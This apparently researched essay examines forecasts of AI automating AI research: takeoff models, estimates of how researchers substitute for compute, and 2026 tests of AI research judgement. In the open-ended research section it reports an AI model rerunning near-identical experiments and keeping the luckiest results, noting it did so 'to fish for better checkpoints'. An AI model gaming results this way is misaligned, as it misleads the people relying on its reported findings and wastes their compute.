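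Superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder in 26% of the model's simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own probabilities are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because AI may speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out. Lifland also thinks that a company with vast amounts of labor could move into research that needs less compute. Davidson had made the same argument for a higher ρ, and Lifland uses it to adjust the model's results by judgement.

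Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff than for timelines. He suspected that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have huge amounts of compute by then and the first AI to automate research would probably use it inefficiently. He also thought that, for now, arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any single parameter. Putting taste outside the CES function is an example of a modeling choice that matters in this way, since no value of ρ can undo it.

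### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found the model too complex and too sensitive to some of its assumptions. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reduced the 33 parameters to eight. The heart of this version is one equation:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S′ is the rate at which software efficiency improves, L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does 99% of the tasks, they can concentrate on the last 1%, which has the same effect as having 100 times as much labor.

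Several of Kwa's assumptions slow the forecast: AI never fully automates research, one task can't replace another, and taste has no separate term. The model is more optimistic than the original in one respect, because it combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling.

The missing ceiling matters less than one might expect because Kwa gives labor a small weight. The ranges for the exponents imply that this weight, a, is between about 0.1 and 0.35. With compute fixed, automating 99% of research would make it only 1.6 to 5 times faster. In the AI Futures Model's CES function, a hundredfold increase in coding labor produces a speedup of about 2 to 3 times, so the two models give fairly similar results at this point.

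In the simpler model's median simulation, AI still automates 99% of AI research in 2032, and by 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times today's. But Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and METR finds that this growth adds more to research output than labor growth does. The forecast is therefore evidence that AI progress could be very fast if companies keep building data centers, but it is little evidence of how fast a company could progress using only the chips it already has.

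### The dispute over extreme inputs

Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model uses a CES function instead of Cobb-Douglas, which is the special case where ρ = 0, since the model's central ρ of about −0.15 is close to 0 and the plausible range includes 0. As Kwa recalls, Lifland answered that in a Cobb-Douglas function unlimited compute gives unlimited progress even if labor never grows, which is implausible.

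Lifland was thinking of unlimited compute with fixed labor, the opposite of the critics' concern about unlimited labor with fixed compute. A negative ρ produces a ceiling in both cases. With equal weights, both ceilings are about 87, so a judgement about one extreme helps to determine the other.

Kwa found unlimited progress less implausible. He guessed that developers with infinite compute could build superintelligence within days or weeks, a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times. After that, they might take months to find algorithms that humans would need billions of years to find with today's compute. The first guess is not far above the CES ceiling of 87. The second supports Kwa's view more strongly, but it relies on superintelligence doing the research, which hugely increases cognitive labor, so it doesn't test what compute can do while labor stays fixed.

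Kwa also replied that the choice of formula hardly matters, because the effective ratio of labor to compute changes only by a factor of 10 to 100 during the forecast period. Kwa meant the forecast to cover the years before AI automates research, when compute is growing too. The two formulas do give fairly close results in that range. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in effective labor speeds up research 10 times in a Cobb-Douglas function and 6.7 times in a CES function with a ρ of −0.155. For a millionfold increase, the figures are 1,000 and 43. AI 2027's later milestones combine fixed compute with an enormous workforce, so the choice of formula matters a great deal there.

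Kwa's other main complaint was about the December model's dates. The model used METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kwa found that changing one assumption about the trend in time horizon could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### The 2026 revisions

The authors shortened their timelines several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of in 2027, though they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and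 Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

In August they addressed the weakness that Kwa had criticized. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in the time horizon method and gives the most weight to a new one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach about 20 for an Automated Coder. He also estimated that the gain, uplift minus 1, was doubling every five months. At that rate it would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, reaching 19 in May 2028. After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030.

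Because experiment compute is scarce, a coding uplift of 20 would give a much smaller research multiplier.

The August update slowed the forecast takeoff by allowing for retraining time, but other changes sped it up. After seeing unpublished tests of AI research taste, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. He also raised his estimate of the gap between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4. If the logarithm of taste grows in proportion to both, these changes raise m by about 16%. In the simplified equations, m would go from about 80% of β to a little over 90%, still just short of a taste-only singularity. Kokotajlo's estimate of how quickly taste improves was already 3, which would put m above β if his other parameters matched Lifland's.

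The largest revision came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the findings that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

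In one method, the authors kept the old model and discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7. The remaining simulations had a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later because the recent acceleration then looked less steep. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and the other simple extrapolations ranged from late 2027 to mid-2028.

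The filtered forecast deserves less weight than the simpler ones. It relies on the small share of simulations that fit an observation that was very unlikely under the model, and those simulations also tend to have parameters that favor fast takeoffs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find the reason, the model's forecasts for the period after full automation are especially uncertain.

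In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued that faster AI research at Anthropic is no evidence about the step from automated research to general superintelligence, which may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI. The model's makers had themselves described this part of it, the translation from research ability into general ability, as "very rough" in December. Even if taste frees AI research from the limits of experiment compute, AI systems might still need real-world data that is slow to collect to become the best at everything else.

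## How far do researchers substitute for compute? The estimates

Every forecast in this dispute depends on σ, but the forecasters took its value from factory data, small surveys or their own judgement. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it using data they collected on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the CES function to 27 observations, each for one company in one year. One version gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean no speedup ceiling. The other gave a σ of about zero, which would make extra researchers useless unless the company could also run more experiments.

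### How spending reveals σ

Suppose a company wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company buys more compute per employee. The more easily compute replaces labor, the more it buys. In the CES function, the relationship is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. As in Oberfield and Raval's study, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to about σ% more compute per employee.

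Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. In this version of the model, that can happen only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The other version counts near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the largest training runs, so the input is research compute divided by training compute. It gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

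The same history can support both conclusions. For example, suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, a company's research compute per employee grows fourfold, and its largest training run grows eightfold.

- **Counting raw compute:** The price halved and the company bought four times as much per employee. That is a strong response to a lower price, and it implies a σ of 2.
- **Counting near-frontier experiments:** Each experiment now needs eight times as much compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much. The company runs half as many per employee. That is a weak response to a higher price, and it implies a σ of 0.5.

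In both cases the company spends twice as much on compute per employee. If compute got cheaper, the extra spending suggests that the company was replacing labor with compute. If experiments got more expensive, it suggests that the company could not do without them.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods (standard errors in parentheses):

| Data or method | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
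|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate is an important exception. It implies that labor and compute are mild complements, with a ceiling of about 325 if the two have equal weight. It also falls within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Forethought favored. But it is only about one standard error below 1, so it is also compatible with no ceiling.

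The standard errors in the table leave out much of the uncertainty about the data. When Whitfill and Wu simulated that uncertainty, the errors for the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. With the larger error, the near-frontier version is compatible with a σ of up to about 0.7, the value Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing.

### Doubts about the data

The weakest figure is the one for research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. They warn that if the ratio changed a lot, the near-frontier estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

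The problem is serious because the near-frontier version measures experiments by that same ratio. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of experiments never changes in the data. The regression can then show only how headcount moved with prices and training compute, and it showed that headcount hardly responded to prices.

The ratio itself may be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. Much of the compute listed as training in OpenAI's accounts may therefore have gone to experiments.

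A commenter on an earlier online version pointed out another possible problem. Whitfill and Wu had estimated training compute from a public database of notable models. Their method implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that an error of constant size would not affect σ, because the regression uses only changes. That is correct, but an error that varied with the relative price of compute would bias σ, and that price kept falling throughout the decade studied.

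The data on people are also rough. The headcounts include product and operations staff. Wages come from financial statements for most years at DeepMind, but only for 2016 to 2018 at OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They also treat all labor as the same, and companies could not buy much extra speed or intelligence in those years, so the data can't show whether faster or smarter workers replace compute more easily than additional workers do.

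Another objection is that companies may not buy the cheapest mix of inputs. One commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its research by 1.5 times, and doubling its chips by only 1.18 times. With the cheapest mix, a company would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. But OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. The authors agreed that bulk discounts on chips and the cost of hiring very quickly could distort their estimate.

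### Which version to believe

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates in the paper, but in the earlier version they preferred the near-frontier one and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result. But they admitted that this logic was "far from airtight", because an extra variable can make the estimate worse when both models are wrong.

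Neither result is believable if taken literally. With a σ of 2.58, a company with enough researchers could make unlimited progress without running any experiments. With a σ of zero, a company that could not run more near-frontier experiments would gain nothing from more researchers. Whitfill also suggested that σ might fall over time, in which case AI research could accelerate for a while and then stall.

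In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labor's weight is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI.

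A commenter pointed out that in the model, better software only adds AI workers. If it also reduces the compute that experiments need, as Patel and Davidson had argued, research can keep accelerating even when σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu agreed, and one of them called this "an update for me". They also acknowledged that this undermined their raw-compute estimate, because the price of effective compute would have fallen faster than they had assumed.

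In the near-frontier version, the commenter's argument works only if the company stops advancing the frontier for a while, much as Greenblatt had suggested.

### The returns to research at OpenAI

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill took a different approach in 2025. Instead of estimating σ, they estimated r, the returns to research, from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025, and then calculated what would happen with a fixed supply of compute if σ were 1. They used four figures:

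- OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year. (The rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor.)
- Its staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, or about threefold a year.
- Compute has a weight of 0.67 in research, and labor has the remaining 0.33.

Ho and Whitfill derived the weight from OpenAI's budget, assuming that a company spends on each input in proportion to its importance. OpenAI's 2024 spending on salaries and research compute gives a compute share of 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two figures.

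If software has improved at a steady rate, r is the growth of software divided by the weighted growth of the inputs:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

With growing compute, this is close to the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. With fixed compute, only the labor part of research can grow:

0.96 × 0.33 ≈ 0.3

At 0.3, the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself.

The result depends heavily on how quickly software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the annual improvement that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all of the methods used to build a model. Keeping Ho and Whitfill's other figures gives:

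| Annual improvement in software efficiency | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |

To reach 1 with compute fixed, software would have to have improved about 33-fold a year.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were above 1, but the uncertainty was large. Reducing these estimates by two thirds to account for fixed compute puts them all below 1. The true values could be higher, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would lower the growth of the inputs and raise r.

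*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a similar return to research, 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), before any discount for scarce experiments. The return is measured by how efficiently AI systems turn compute into research labor. A software intelligence explosion happens in 49% of the simulations, which by design leave out experiment compute. If Ho and Whitfill's discount applied here too, even the top of the interval would fall to about 0.8. The forecast of roughly even odds therefore depends on companies having enough compute for experiments.

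### What this means for a one-time speedup

The AI R&D progress multiplier can be high even if r is low. Research would still speed up when AI first took over the work, but with a low r, AI can't keep accelerating its own research on fixed hardware.

The size of the initial jump depends on the weight of compute, which in a Cobb-Douglas function is an exponent. If compute has an exponent of a, making every worker 30 times faster on the same chips speeds up research by 30^(1 − a). AI 2027's assumption that a company with a tenth of its compute would work at 40% of its normal speed implies an exponent of about 0.4:

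| Basis for the exponent | Exponent on compute | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speedup if workers are 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack poll, median answer | 0.22 | 60% | 14 |
| AI 2027's adjusted figure | 0.40 | 40% | 7.75 |
| Equal weights, as in Davidson and Houlden's forecast | 0.50 | 32% | 5.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill's compute share | 0.67 | 21% | 3.1 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for the compute share, 59% to 75%, gives a speedup between 2.3 and 4. Using their central value in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation from polls would lower the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher from 26 to about 11, with AI 2027's adjustments for extra workers, better workers and sameness unchanged.

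The estimates of 3.1 and 7.75 differ because one comes from asking researchers and the other from looking at budgets. Polls probably understate the importance of compute, as Erdil argued, and budgets probably overstate it. If companies can't hire as many excellent researchers as they would like at current salaries, those researchers are worth more than they are paid, and the salary bill understates the importance of labor. The true exponent may therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.67.

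All of these speedups also assume a σ of 1 and would be smaller if σ were lower. A budget can show how much an extra 1% of compute is worth today, but not how much it would be worth to a company with 900 times as much labor.

### A model in which only compute matters

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, went further and left labor out of their model. They assumed that the pace of algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and on how hard new ideas are to find. They chose this assumption because it was plausible and simple, and they state that it rules out a software intelligence explosion.

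One model forecasts what happens if companies can't keep adding compute so quickly. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has OpenAI's compute. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Based on OpenAI's own spending projections, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

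Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Larger training runs produced longer time horizons at a fairly steady rate, as the model predicts. But this result covers only what a company gets from training a larger model with known methods, and leaves open whether finding new methods takes compute, labor or both.

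The forecast changes little if labor is included. Using Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that halving the growth of compute would then slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They assumed that the human staff grows 1.6-fold a year, so the calculation does not cover the case that matters for AI 2027, in which a company's labor suddenly grows by a factor of hundreds.

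### Why past growth can't settle the question

A model that omits labor can fit past data almost as well as one that includes it, because staff and compute grew together. Whitfill and colleagues note that the same investment pays for both.

Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI show how little the past rules out. For any weight on compute, there is a value of r that reproduces the observed improvement in software exactly:

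| Weight on compute | r needed to match the past | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0 |

All four rows fit the same history, even though AI research accelerates on fixed hardware in the top row and extra labor contributes nothing in the bottom row. Only the budget share favors one row over the others, and that inference depends on assuming that OpenAI spends its money efficiently.

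Whitfill and Wu tried to get around this problem by using changes in prices. But compute got cheaper in the same years that training runs grew, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in their regression. Labor and compute look like substitutes or complements depending on what effect they attribute to training compute.

### The proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of existing data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They proposed giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each improved the software. With random budgets, the best teams would not tend to be the ones with the most compute. They also proposed testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. If most work well, companies need fewer near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu also planned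 randomized trials to measure σ.

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They ask AI companies to give teams random amounts of both labor and compute, though as of September 2026 this was still only a request. They acknowledge that the experiment would be expensive and suggest two cheaper options. Companies could use AI workers in place of human ones, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

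The survey of managers would be easy to run, but it could hardly distinguish between the two sides. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is 0.7, and no manager can estimate progress precisely enough to tell these apart. A hundredfold increase in labor speeds up research 10 times if σ is 1 and 3.7 times if σ is 0.7, a difference that an experiment could detect. Companies can't hire 100 times as many people for a test, but they could give a project 100 times as many AI workers.

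Several tests of AI research agents in 2026 recorded how much compute the agents used, though none of them randomized labor and compute separately:

- In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents could each use up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a model. Agents that used more did not produce better models. One used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 hours each.
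- *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent working on the same model. Here the runs that used more compute did score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. But an agent may simply keep going when its search is going well.
- In *ResearchGym* (2026), the agents' results usually stopped improving after about nine hours. They spent much of the remaining budget on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments.

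The agents in *RSI Arena* differed in skill and chose how much compute to use, so the lack of correlation does not show that compute was unimportant. A weak agent may use all of its chip time and still get a poor result. The *ResearchGym* result suggests that its agents ran out of good ideas before compute, so more chips would not have helped them much, though better agents might have used the same compute well.

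*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that comes closer to the proposed experiment. Experimenters can change an agent's budget while keeping everything else the same, and the environment stops the agent when the money runs out. The agent chooses how to split the budget among producing data, training models and evaluating them. To estimate σ, experimenters would also have to vary AI labor independently of experiment compute.

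Even then, results from small models might not apply to large ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether a new method works at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

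## Can better research judgement replace experiments?

AI 2027's multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on superhuman research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland had only a small survey of human researchers as evidence, but in 2026 several groups tested the judgement of AI systems directly. The best system needed less than half as much compute as human experts did on small, well-defined problems, but AI agents with thousands of dollars to spend achieved little on open-ended ones.

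### Three ways to save compute

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) calls research taste a "compute efficiency multiplier". Better judgement could save compute in three ways, each with its own limit.

Better judgement lets a researcher choose better experiments, and the gain depends on how many of today's experiments are wasted. If only one in ten is useful, a researcher who ran only the useful ones would learn ten times as much from the same compute. If half are useful, perfect selection would only double the pace. Any larger gain would require better experiments than anyone now thinks of.

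A researcher can also learn more from each result, but random variation limits how much. Two training runs with the same design give slightly different scores, and detecting an improvement half as large usually takes four times as many runs. A researcher with good judgement can recognise that a small gain may be luck, but still needs compute to check whether the gain is real.

Finally, a researcher can do smaller runs. This could save the most compute, because a test at 1% of full size uses 1% as much. It works only if small runs predict the results of large ones.

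### A direct test of research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. To separate this from programming skill, they split the work between two AIs. The system being tested described an experiment in words, read the results and decided what to try next. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it. Human experts used the same coding AI.

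The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models, fine-tuning existing ones and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks and keep them secret so that no model can have seen the answers. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, within 120 hours of real time. Thinking does not count towards the 40 hours.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

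The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert attempt takes 40 hours of computing to reach a score and an AI system reaches it in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score compared with the best expert's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
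| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

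The final scores have not accelerated in this way. They have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the best experts. The two measures differ because progress on a task slows as the score rises, so a system that finishes slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The time saved is valuable to a company with fixed compute, which can start its next project sooner. But the AIs are mostly reaching expert-level solutions faster, and their final solutions are only slightly better.

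Those solutions were also conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. Most of the stronger ones combined published techniques, and none contained a new component. The same was true of the solutions from human experts, who also had 40 hours.

### Where the savings came from

The models' advantage does not seem to come from reading results more carefully. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check a result.

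Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance when to stop a run. The extra thinking made it another 1.38 times as efficient, for 53% more money, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 leaves open the possibility of no gain. The results suggest that extra thinking can replace some experiments, at least on small problems.

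An AI that could predict a result would not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given earlier results from the same project. The best models close about half the gap between guessing that the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Their ability to predict results is therefore improving much more slowly than we would expect from the compute multiplier.

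### What this says about frontier research

AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher needs about ten times the research taste of the best human. The compute multiplier would rise from 2.3 to 10 in a little over six months if it kept doubling every three months, or in about eleven months if it doubled every five.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. This raised the model's probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that every other part of research taste improves just as quickly, and that results from one chip apply to a frontier company.

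There are good reasons to doubt those assumptions:

- **The human standard is fairly low.** It is the best of about three people on each task, and AI 2027 compares its AIs with the best researcher at a leading company.
- **The tasks have a clear score.** Frontier researchers often have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to make the drop statistically significant, and the experts had not faced the same handicap.
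- **Someone else chose the problems.** In TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, Anthropic estimated that human researchers agreed with its preferred choices only 77% of the time. If experts disagree this often about which project is better, measuring an AI's ability to choose projects will be hard.
- **Each task used a single chip.** A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean getting the result with half the chips. A large company runs many experiments at once, which gives it fewer chances to learn from one result before designing the next.

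The test may also understate the AIs' ability in other ways. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could spend far more on each AI attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to tune the setup, and AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to have good taste.

The AI Futures Model is based on the assumption that taste keeps its value when compute is scarce. One result from Jaffe and Sherburn weakly supports this. When they counted only the first 10 hours of each run, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. If judgement mattered less when there were fewer experiments to apply it to, we would expect the multiplier to fall. The support is weak because the result covers only a fourfold change in compute, while AI 2027's forecast depends on taste keeping its value when a company has hundreds of times more labor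 per chip.

The trend also matters less if people still do part of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn added the trend to the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed all of the research, software progress would sustain itself under most of that model's assumptions about how much it helps to have better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

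### Open-ended research

Tests that ask for new ideas have gone much worse for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as much as an attempt in TasteVal.

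GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The method seems to have been a copy of earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models spent some of their compute rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher who does this learns almost nothing from the extra runs, and colleagues may waste more compute building on a false result.

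Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but they did not match its results either. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing which idea was good was not enough, because the model also had to recognize that the early failures were not evidence against the idea.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

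They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped these hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets that could not have settled the question. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

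In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had come close to the best experts, with a multiplier of 0.84. Its failure here suggests that being good at improving a known score does not make a model good at deciding what evidence would answer a question. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

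Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent, so they did not fail for lack of money to think. Small tests also saved them little compute. A test too small to detect an effect can make a researcher abandon a good idea, which is a greater loss than the compute saved.

Running thousands of such agents might not help. Tadepalli points out that in many standard models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. With fixed compute, the extra agents would also have to share the same chips.

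These tests provide little evidence about where a compute ceiling might lie, because the agents ran out of good ideas before reaching one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the Kirgis study, warns that limited compute could still slow progress after agents overcome their current weaknesses. The tests also used older models than Opus 5.5, and models are improving quickly.

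### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Even a researcher with perfect judgement would need large experiments if small ones gave misleading results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied how much the benefits of past improvements depended on scale. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

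Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements from that period. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, which is too high because some of the improvements overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied separate gains in the same way to get their discarded estimate of 417. Including published estimates for improvements that Gundlach's team could not test brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

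Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, using models of up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

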